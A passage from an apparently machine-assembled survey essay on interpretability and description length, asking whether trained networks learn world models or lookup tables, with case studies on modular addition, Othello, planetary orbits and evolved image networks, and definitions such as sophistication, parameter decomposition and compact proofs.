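Other networks learn the same function differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which Nanda's transformers used three to eight frequencies, while simple networks with one hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (56 for 113). In some of that work, changing the training settings alone produced a qualitatively different mechanism. The paper itself proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies all of them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes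 the circles in a two-layer network to a "lottery ticket" effect, in which features favored by the random starting weights come to dominate during training.

Nanda and colleagues explained their networks but did not measure how many bits the weights need. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues recorded the falling complexity of the weights in their network for arithmetic modulo 97, but did not work out how it computes its answers. Neither group showed that the weights became simpler because circles replaced stored answers, though that is a natural guess.

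### Arithmetic in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, makes a similar claim about language models and ordinary addition. On their account, a model represents a number as a point on a helix made up of several circles and a straight line for the number's size. To add two numbers, the model combines their points to get the point for the sum.

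*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, describes language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Many units each apply a rough rule, which may hold only for a certain range of numbers, and the right answer is the one that most of the rules support. One unit in layer 30, for example, responds to answers between 4 and 6 and to a pattern in the answer's digits. Anthropic's Claude seems to combine rough rules in this way when it adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates that the sum is about 92, another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95.

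A rough rule of this kind applies to many sums, unlike a row in a lookup table. The two accounts are also closer than their titles suggest. A circle that goes round once every ten numbers encodes the last digit, so a unit that responds to answers ending in 5 could count as a heuristic in one account and part of a helix in the other. The accounts differ more on whether the pieces form one procedure that works for all numbers.

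Some evidence from behaviour suggests that trained networks don't always use a single procedure for the same task. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 how many things a person has who owns 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. It answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. A single procedure for adding shouldn't depend on what one is counting. Three trials of one question are weak evidence, though, and GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that the separate procedures may have merged into one, or that there may now be enough of them to cover every common case.

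### The board in an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this network has 25 million weights.

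Li and colleagues could read the state of the board from the activations. When they edited the activations to change the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Their probes were nonlinear, however, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe might itself be computing the board. This worry is reasonable because the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work it out from any activations that preserve the list.

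*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, can read the Othello board from a network's activations if it classifies each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a description relative to the current player suits its task better. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations also edits the network's internal board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe that turns 512 activations into three scores for each of the 64 squares was almost perfect on games it had not seen. It worked even on a network with one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and matched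 their internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy.

The Othello networks are the strongest evidence that a network trained only to predict can build a world model in the strict sense. The internal states correspond to states of the board, and the edits show that the network uses them. There is more doubt about how it updates them. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found the network follows many local rules instead of the general rule of the game. One is roughly that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. This rule doesn't check who owned B4 and C4, so on its own it will sometimes be wrong.

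A set of local rules can still cover the whole game. Each way to flip a line of discs in Othello is defined by the square of the move, the direction and the number of discs flipped, which gives 960 cases. A small program with one correct rule for each case could update any board in any game, and no test on legal games would distinguish it from a program with a single general rule. I would still call it a world model, because its steps match what happens on the board, even though it handles the game's dynamics case by case.

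### Orbits with and without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied planetary orbits, a familiar historical example of the difference between predicting well and having a model of the environment. Kepler could predict the orbits by describing them as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws, recorded 1,000 positions from each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

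Each position consists of two coordinates, and each coordinate takes one of 7,000 values, so a plain list of the training data needs about 256 billion bits. The weights, at 16 bits each, take up 1.7 billion bits, less than 1% of that, so the network can't have stored the positions one by one. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) above 0.9999. The network is therefore the type of compact and accurate predictor that the argument from shortness is about.

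To test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues briefly retrained it on new tasks and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned to describe a solar system by masses, relative positions and velocities, it should easily learn other quantities that depend only on these. They first tried 100 made-up quantities of this kind, and the retrained network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states.

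They then trained it to output the force on each planet, and it did poorly. They searched for a formula that fitted its predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depends only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one of the masses. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law from every sample.

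The same test gave poor results for Othello. Training a transformer on the game did not improve how similarly it treated two games that reach the same board (it scored 0.70, against 0.71 without that training). Mamba, a network of another design, often got squares wrong when Vafa and colleagues retrained it to output the whole board, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Mamba had kept enough of the board to predict legal moves. These results don't contradict the successful probes, because a network can use a board to predict moves without using it to learn another task.

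Vafa and colleagues chose to test how the network learns rather than look inside it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) did look inside, in *From Kepler to Newton*, and blame much of the failure on how the data was presented to the network. The network treated the 7,000 values of a coordinate as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from examples which values are close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the published network with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly compute a force.

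Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler set of orbits. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use, and probed for the force and for the numbers that describe the ellipse's shape and direction.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Accuracy over long predictions |
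|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | higher |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | lower |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler would, while the second computes forces, as Newton would. The multiplier and the simulator for the falling stone differ in the same way. The two networks presumably have almost the same number of weights, since they differ only in how much of the past they receive as input, and the one that doesn't compute forces is more accurate.

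The evidence for the forces is weaker than for the Othello board because it comes from probes without edits. The force is a simple function of the planet's position, which the network receives as input, and even the ellipse network reached 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can only find what the researcher already knows to look for. They describe curve-fitting as close to memorising, which seems too harsh, since an ellipse is a real regularity of orbits.

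### Two networks for one picture

The closest thing to a controlled test of the second step is an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who compared networks with the same output but different histories. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position as input and giving the pixel's colour as output, so a 256 by 256 picture shows the network's complete function for all 65,536 inputs. One can also draw any hidden unit's activation as a picture to see how the network builds up the result.

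The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from each generation. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures and sometimes added units. Nobody had set a target, and one line of descent ended in a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, and the result looks identical.

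In the evolved network, the units show left-right symmetric patterns from an early layer on, and features such as the eyes and the mouth each appear once and affect the whole skull. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and left-right symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes to the trained network distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved type a unified factored representation and the trained type a fractured entangled representation, in which the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated concepts together.

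Kumar and colleagues also looked for order in combinations of units, in case it was there instead of in single units, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network was still disorderly. They found the same contrast between evolved and trained networks for a butterfly and an apple. Three pictures are a small sample, and the evolved networks are rare successes that people picked from a vast number that produced meaningless blobs. The experiment shows that a more orderly network exists for each of these pictures and that ordinary training missed it, but it can't show how often that happens in larger networks.

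The skull is a regular function, but the trained network doesn't use its most obvious regularity until the last step. A regular function therefore doesn't imply a mechanism that uses the regularity. The table network was also a counterexample, but it was built by hand, whereas this network was trained. A skull has no dynamics, so the experiment has no bearing on world models.

Kumar and colleagues did not measure the description length of either network. The two have the same architecture, so their uncompressed sizes are equal, and their outputs are nearly the same, so K(f) doesn't distinguish them either. Their compressed sizes might differ a great deal. The evolved network has only 24 different activation patterns, and many of its units merely copy a value to the next layer, so its weights probably have a much shorter description. If so, the pair would fit the argument from shortness quite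 well, because the disorderly trained network would not count as short. If the trained weights compressed equally far, the pair would be a counterexample. Compressing the published networks could settle the question.

An older experiment described by Kumar and colleagues hints that well-organised networks may also be smaller. Woolley and Stanley (2011) used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks toward fixed Picbreeder images, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. But Kumar and colleagues also warn against equating good organisation with compression. The shortest network for the skull image might have no separate control for the mouth, because producing a single picture doesn't require one.

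The difference between such networks can matter even if their outputs agree. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that continue learning and reports that the evolved type retains more of what it learned before.

### Training for compressible activations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get orderly networks from ordinary training. They added a small second network, called a unified factored organizer, which compresses the main network's activations to two or four numbers and then reconstructs them. Training penalises the main network for the reconstruction errors, so it has to solve its task with activations that are easy to compress. The organizer learns mostly from the activations it already reconstructs well. Otherwise it would adapt to the messy ones, and the main network would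 no longer be pushed to simplify them.

For the butterfly, this produced symmetric units more often, though not with every random start, and the networks drew its small body slightly less well. For the numerical test, division modulo 97, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 problems and counted the steps until it got 99% of the other half right. They ran each version eight times. The table gives the results for the fastest type of organizer, which compresses the network's attention weights. These weights control how much each position in the input draws on the others.

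| Training | Median steps to 99% on new problems | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and an organizer that learns from all activations | 38,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and a random organizer that never learns | no median | 1 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

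Other types of organizer gave smaller gains of two to eight times with weight decay, and one type without weight decay succeeded in only one of eight runs. Sheppard and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error for one small task, so the exact factors may not carry over to others. Still, pressure towards compressible activations clearly made the network switch earlier from memorising to a general method, as one would expect if storing answers takes more room than computing them.

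Sheppard and colleagues measure compressibility by how well a small network can rebuild the activations, whereas the argument about weights counts the bits needed for the weights. A pure lookup table can also have simple activations. In the table network for sums modulo 113, each hidden unit responds to exactly one pair of numbers, so those two numbers describe everything it does. A small network might still rebuild such isolated responses poorly. Sheppard and colleagues did not work out which method their networks used for division.

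Kumar and colleagues compared mechanisms without measuring any form of length. Sheppard and colleagues measured the compressibility of activations but did not identify the mechanism. Vafa and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did not measure the compressed size of their networks' weights or anything like it. None of these studies reports both the description length of a network's weights and the mechanism of the same network, and the argument from shortness requires both.

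### Tables of shallow circuits

Many of these findings come from small networks, and researchers disagree about what they imply for large language models. On one view, a language model is in effect a huge table of shallow circuits, each a short chain of steps that recognises a pattern and shifts the prediction of the next token. The chains must be short because a single pass has only about a hundred layers, and the model writes down just one token, or about 16 bits, between passes. One suggested reason for this structure is that training adjusts each weight to do better on particular examples, which favours local fixes. Evolution selects random changes by their effect over a whole lifetime, which favours mechanisms that are useful everywhere.

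*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a short unfinished note, makes a related claim about behaviour alone: a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. For example, it says that slightly changing the rules of chess would weaken a good human player a little and a language model much more. The note allows that a model can handle a rare task by splitting it into common ones. This exception weakens the theory considerably, because nearly any task can be split into common ones if the pieces are small enough.

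The main reply to the circuit view is that shallow circuits can compose. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1, is a lookup table with four rows. Any computer can be built from such gates, so we learn little about a whole system from knowing that each part is a small table. The token limit is also less restrictive than it seems, because a transformer can use its internal states at all earlier positions as well as the tokens. When a model reasons in writing over thousands of tokens, each pass adds a little to a much longer calculation.

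Others reply that some of the structure is general, even if it takes few layers. The circle method for modular addition fits into a one-layer transformer and gets every sum right. Defenders of the circuit view answer that modular addition is a very simple task, and that a rich model of the world in a few circuits would be a different matter. They may be right that nobody has found such a model, but the helix for ordinary addition is at least a step beyond modular addition. Sheppard and colleagues also cite findings that language models arrange days of the week, colours and counts along smooth, low-dimensional curves in their activations. On the other side, they cite a 2026 result by Dong and colleagues, in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that did not affect meaning.

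Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the same model may have orderly representations for topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. They point to work by Morris and colleagues (2026), who argue that language models memorise their training data until the amount of data passes a threshold relative to the size of the model, and only then begin to generalise. This is an experimental version of the argument from shortness, since a network stops storing answers when it runs out of room for them. But either a few general circuits or many partial ones can replace the stored answers, and knowing the threshold doesn't help predict which a network will learn.

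## Definitions of a model that look beyond length

A description's length includes every bit, whether the bit encodes a rule or an accident of training. Some proposed definitions of a model count only the part of the description that encodes a pattern. Others are based on how a network uses its weights, or on how hard it is to prove that the network works.

### Pattern and noise

A two-part description first states a pattern and then adds the details that the pattern leaves open. In an example from Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, a record of observations of the planets splits into the laws of gravity and the settings of the particular observations. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a general version in which the patterns are finite sets of strings. Suppose S is such a set and x is one of its members. Write K(S) for the length of the shortest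 program that lists S and then stops. We can describe x by this program followed by the position of x in the list, which takes log2 |S| bits, so

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log2 |S| + c.

Kolmogorov's structure function gives the fewest bits of detail that remain if the pattern may take up at most α bits:

h_x(α) = the least log2 |S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Sophistication, a measure due to Koppel, is the length of the shortest pattern that makes the whole description no longer than it has to be, give or take c bits:

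soph_c(x) = the least K(S) over all sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) + log2 |S| ≤ K(x) + c.

Koppel's own version uses functions instead of sets, but the two versions agree up to a multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. The table gives a good set for each of three strings of a million bits. The survey *Algorithmic statistics* uses a string like the third as an example.

| String x | Set S | K(S) | log2 of the size of S |
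|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | only x itself | a few dozen bits | 0 |
| Coin flips | all strings of a million bits | a few dozen bits | 1,000,000 |
| Half coin flips, then half zeros | all strings whose second half is zeros | a few dozen bits | 500,000 |

The constant string and the random string both have very low sophistication, although their values of K differ by almost a million bits. For the zeros, the structure function h_x drops to 0 once α is large enough to state the length and the word "zeros". For the coin flips, however, each further bit of pattern can fix at most one more flip, so h_x falls by only one bit for each bit added to α. Vereshchagin and Vitányi regard the bits of the smallest good set as the meaningful information in x and the rest as noise.

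*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of a sophisticated string, a list that records whether each program shorter than n bits ever stops. The list can be described in about n bits, as can a string of n coin flips, but its structure is very complicated.

### Why trained weights have little sophistication

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, wanted a measure that would be high for cream half mixed into coffee and low before and after mixing. They rejected sophistication because the output of any short program that tosses coins almost certainly has low sophistication. The pattern in such an output can be the set of all outputs about as probable as it, and describing that set takes little more than describing the program.

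A similar argument applies to trained weights. Suppose a training run, including its code, data and seed, is a program of 30,000 bits that prints the weights in 2 × 10^14 steps, and no description is much shorter. Let S be the set of all strings that some program of at most 30,000 bits prints within 2 × 10^14 steps. A program of perhaps a hundred bits can list S by running all the candidates and stopping each one at the limit. S has fewer than 2^30,001 members, so the two-part description takes about 30,100 bits. If c is at least that extra hundred, the sophistication of the weights is at most about a hundred bits. The "pattern" is only that some program of this length prints the weights in this time, so we learn nothing about the network from it. The same set works for both the memorising checkpoint and the general one, and a similar set with larger limits works for a large language model.

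The argument fails only if every nearly shortest description takes so long to run that no short program can even state a limit above its running time. The main theorem of Antunes and Bauwens makes this precise by comparing sophistication with logical depth, here the least running time of any program at most c bits longer than the shortest. Let bb(t) be the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then stops. For 2 × 10^14 steps this is a few dozen bits, because a short loop can count that far. The theorem says that

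soph_c(x) and bb(depth_c(x))

agree up to a multiple of log |x|, both in their values and in the allowance c. One half of the proof is simple. In the version with functions, the pattern is a program that gives an output for every possible data string. If we run it on all data strings of the right length, the total time exceeds the time needed to rebuild x, and the program that does this is hardly longer than the pattern. So sophistication and depth measure nearly the same thing, but on the scale of bb every feasible running time is tiny.

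Both measures are also hard to use in practice. Neither logical depth nor sophistication is computable. A better compressor gives a better upper bound on K, but Aaronson and colleagues point out that approximating sophistication requires searching for a good set and a good description of x within it at the same time. They consider logical depth even harder to estimate. Sophistication is also unstable. Antunes and Bauwens prove that, for infinitely many strings, raising the allowance from c to c plus a multiple of log c lowers sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length.

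*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) concludes that this theory does not describe strings in the physical world, since only strings that hold a lot of information about which programs stop can have an interesting structure function. Its remedy, taken from statistical practice, is to restrict the patterns. Aaronson and colleagues similarly suggest limiting the programs' time or memory, and in their experiments they smooth the picture of the coffee cup and compress the result. Rounding a network's weights before compressing them is similar. Somebody has to choose how much to smooth or round, but with a network one can check whether the rounding changes its answers.

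### A map from the network to the world

Sophistication splits up the weights regardless of what they are for. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from the activations and examine how these relate to the world. All three had worked on the Othello network whose internal representation of the board researchers could read and edit.

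Their definition has the following parts. The world is in some state w. An observation function α turns it into the network's input. The first part of the network, f1, turns the input into activations, and the second part, f2, turns the activations into the output. A world model consists of a simplified picture M of the world, a function φ that takes each state of the world to its picture, and a readout g that takes activations to pictures, such that

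g(f1(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w. Observing the world, running the first part of the network and applying the readout must give the same picture as simplifying the world directly. Mathematicians call a map that respects structure in this way a homomorphism.

Without further limits every network would qualify, because we could choose any g and define φ to match. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. The readout might have to be linear, for example, and φ might have to be something a person can describe. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

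- The model is learned if no function as simple as g can read the picture directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no such function can read the picture from the output.
- It is causal if some aspect of the output that varies depends on the activations only through the picture. If the whole output does, the model is causally complete.

Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the writer was pleased. When the researchers fixed it at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another, the network wrote negative text. This model of the writer's mood is causal but far from complete, since mood doesn't determine the next character.

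The condition that a model be learned excludes quantities that are already easy to compute from the input. In the orbit experiments, a planet's velocity is nearly the difference between its last two positions, so a linear readout of velocity from a network that receives both positions would not show that the network had learned a model. Li and colleagues make a similar point by mentioning a theorem by Takens, under which a long enough window of single measurements is usually sufficient to reconstruct the full state of the system that produced them.

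They also say that perfect accuracy is not enough. A program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their conditions exclude it for two reasons unrelated to its use of a table. Marks in tic-tac-toe never change, so the board is a linear function of the list of moves, and the program's output is itself a board. A program that actually kept track of the board would fail for the same reasons.

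A lookup table for Othello shows the difficulty better. The table is an impossibly large network with one hidden unit for each sequence of moves, which points to the legal moves that follow. A linear readout can give each unit the board that belongs to it. The table's model is learned, because discs change colour and so the board is not a linear function of the moves. It is emergent, because the board is not a linear function of the legal moves either, and causally complete, because the legal moves follow entirely from the board and the player to move. Li and colleagues suggest an extra check that rules the table out, meant for cases where the activations have many more dimensions than the input. The check is to replace f1 with a random function and try to find a readout again. If this works, as it does when every game has its own unit, the original readout was no evidence of a model.

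The definition covers only states of the world. It doesn't require the network to simulate what happens next, so it is weaker than the strict definition of a world model, which includes the dynamics. Li and colleagues also accept approximate matches and allow that a network may combine a model with rules of thumb, as the Othello network seems to.

### Compression of the right regularities

The philosopher David Freeborn keeps compression as a requirement but asks what the network has compressed. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says that a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model's terms to the target, and the system itself can derive the property from the model. On this account, understanding comes in degrees.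 For example, Kepler understood more about orbits than Brahe, and Newton more than Kepler.

Freeborn's notion of memorising comes from minimum description length, the principle that the best hypothesis H about data D minimises L(H) + L(D | H), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. A hypothesis compresses the data only if this sum is shorter than a plain listing of the data. Freeborn considers such compression necessary but not sufficient for a model, because a system can compress its training data by using a coincidence, such as the usual background of a photograph. Freeborn also requires that the regularities belong to the target and hold in new data drawn from it.

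He proposes two tests. In the first, for robustness, we choose a family of changes that should make no difference to the property, such as new lighting in a photograph, and check that the predictions stay nearly the same. In the second, we check whether the description length of the system's method grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as a table's does. He also requires at least a partial mapping between the model's structure and the target's. His example is a student who predicts the decay of barium nuclei with an exponential equation. The equation ignores the randomness of single decays but preserves the relation between the number of nuclei and their rate of decay.

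The robustness test uses only behaviour and would expose the cow detector that relies on grass. It is only as good as the changes chosen for it, though, and Freeborn accepts that this choice depends on one's interests. His requirement that the system do the deriving is stricter than the definition by Li and colleagues in one respect, because a probe that a researcher trains on the finished network isn't part of what the network can do, though it may be evidence that the network carries some information. He suspects that today's networks often have real understanding that is "fractured" into locally reliable pieces.

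### The length of a mechanism

Another option is to look for a short description of the mechanism instead of the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and tries to write it as a sum of lists of the same length, θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C. Each P is a candidate for one mechanism and may spread over many units and layers. The sum should have three properties.

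1. The components add up to the weights of the original network.
2. The network needs as few components as possible for any single input.
3. Each component is simple, which means that its weight matrices have low rank. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in the activations and writes a single direction.)

The quantity to minimise is the description length of the components in use, averaged over inputs. A network can therefore have many mechanisms and still get a short description, if each input needs only a few of them. Braun and colleagues point out that their first property is stricter than requiring the same behaviour, since different weights can produce the same behaviour, and K(f) does not distinguish between them.

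To find the components, their method estimates how much each one matters for an input, runs the network using the sum of only the most important ones, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's. In some cases the method also had to match the original network's hidden activations, because the components might otherwise have produced the right output by a different calculation. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, with a small error.

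*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same three properties in a way that suits larger networks, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one. A helper network assigns every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each position in a text, and the researchers then multiply the piece by

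g + (1 − g) r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays, while one with importance 0 may stay, vanish or shrink. The 2025 method chose r at random. Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversary choose it so as to do the most damage, and train the pieces so that the output survives even then. This excludes explanations in which two supposedly unused pieces have large effects that happen to cancel, since the adversary could remove one and keep the other.

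Each matrix has a remainder for whatever the pieces fail to capture, and the remainder's importance is always 0. Any amount of it must be removable without changing the output. This is meant to separate noise in the weights from the mechanism, which neither compressed size nor sophistication does. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their understanding by editing the pieces by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions.

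Going by the layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the helper network has about 400 million weights, six times as many as the language model it helps to explain. They also leave open whether networks beyond toy examples have a true set of mechanisms to find.

### Short proofs that a network works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure understanding by the length of a proof. To prove that a network gets at least 95% of its answers right on a finite domain, we can always run it on every input, but the length of this proof grows with the size of the domain. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works to cover many inputs with one argument.

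"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses an understanding of a network's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The paper tests 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained from 151 random starts to output the largest of a few numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to need and provide more understanding of the mechanism. When that understanding was more faithful to the network, the proven minimum was closer to the true accuracy.

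The main obstacle was unstructured noise. Trained weights consist of a clean pattern plus small leftovers, and a short proof has to limit the leftovers' effect without examining them one by one. Suppose 512 leftover terms of size 0.01 add to the score of an answer. If their signs are random, the sum is typically about 0.01 × √512 ≈ 0.23. A proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for 5.12. If the right answer leads by 3 points, the network still answers correctly in practice, but the proof fails. These allowances also compound from layer to layer. Checking each combination of terms would fix the problem but make the proof long again.

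The later paper *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross, 2024) studies networks that add modulo a number. It explains the hidden units as approximating an integral by thin rectangles, one per unit, and uses this to bound that layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights.

### Three programs under each definition

We apply the definitions to three systems: the table network for sums modulo 113, an untrained network that a short program generates from a seed, and Levin's search, which runs all programs until one fits the observations. The last column gives the main drawback of applying each definition.

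| Definition | Table network | Seeded network | Search over programs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | low | low | low | uncomputable and unstable |
| World model of Li and colleagues | excluded only by extra conditions | excluded | accepted while the right program runs | one must guess the picture M |
| Freeborn's understanding | depends on the code for its length | excluded | accepted if time doesn't count | one must choose the harmless changes |
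| Parameter decomposition | short per input, but one part per sum | long | depends on how one counts repeats | a large helper network |
| Compact proof | moderate length | nothing to prove | no useful short proof | handwork, and noise |

Requiring high sophistication excludes all three programs, but it also excludes the network that adds with circles, the Othello network and probably every other trained network.

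For the table network, the natural picture M in the definition by Li and colleagues is the sum, drawn as a point on a circle with 113 marks. A linear readout can recover M from the hidden units but not from the input. M is not emergent, because the output is the sum. The circle network fails this condition too, although Li and colleagues name such networks as possible examples of complete causal models. The check with a random function separates the two networks. The table has 12,769 hidden units, so a linear readout can fit any picture, even if we assign the pairs to units at random. In a circle network with 512 hidden units, the readout has only 512 coefficients, far too few to fit 12,769 arbitrary values.

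Freeborn's robustness test can't distinguish the table from a network that understands addition, because changing 5 + 9 to 6 + 8 correctly leaves the answer at 14. His length test gives opposite results depending on the code used to describe the network. The table has one hidden unit per pair of numbers, so a description that lists every unit grows with the number of pairs. But the ten-line program that generates the network hardly grows at all, so if the code may use that program, the table counts as understanding addition.

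Parameter decomposition identifies the mechanism correctly. For 5 + 9 the network needs only the weights into and out of unit (5, 9), and if we leave the subtractions in place, the other weights can shrink or vanish without any effect. So the network can be decomposed into 12,769 components, each serving exactly one pair, much like the rows in Harwood's test for a lookup table. But the components used for any one sum have a very short total length, possibly shorter than for the circle network, which uses all its circles for every sum. A researcher who compared only these lengths could prefer the table, and would have to count the components over the whole domain to see the difference.

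We can prove that the table network adds correctly by reading its 4.34 million weights once, confirming that each unit points to the right sum, and giving a general argument that only one unit responds at a time. This proof is much shorter than running the network on all pairs, which would take about 5.5 × 10^10 multiplications, but it still needs a separate check for every pair. A proof for the ten-line program would be even shorter, so compact proofs distinguish the table from a general method only if they have to start from the finished weights.

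The seeded network is the easiest to exclude. Its output follows no interpretable feature of the world, and it predicts nothing better than chance. A linear probe might still read some facts from its activations, because a wide random layer preserves much of the input, so Li and colleagues need the causal condition. Of these measures, only parameter decomposition gives the opposite result to K(w). The code that generates the weights is short, but random weights don't split into a few simple parts that can each work without the others, so the mechanism has a long description.

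Some seeded programs, such as the one that holds the secret key of the hash environment, contain a model. Freeborn's account would accept it as a model. Under the definition by Li and colleagues, the picture M would have to include values of the hash function, and few people would count a hash function as simple. The simplicity requirement, which keeps the definition from being trivial, would then exclude an exact model.

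Levin's search is harder to classify. While it runs the program that simulates the falling stone, a readout can find the stone's position and speed, but only if we know when and where in memory to look, and the location depends on which program wins. Freeborn attributes understanding to the whole working system. The search derives its predictions by a fixed procedure, so on his view it would seem to understand anything that follows a computable rule. But he also requires a model to be adequate for its purpose, which could exclude a search that takes 2^100 steps to answer.

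A network that loops could carry out the search with few weights, and the list of its parts would be short if we counted each part once. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the active pieces separately for every position in a text, and doing the same for every step of the search would make the description astronomically long. It is easy to prove that the search will eventually settle on a correct program if one exists, since it drops every candidate that makes a mistake. But proving that it already predicts the stone's next position correctly requires finding out which candidate it selects, and in general that means running the search.
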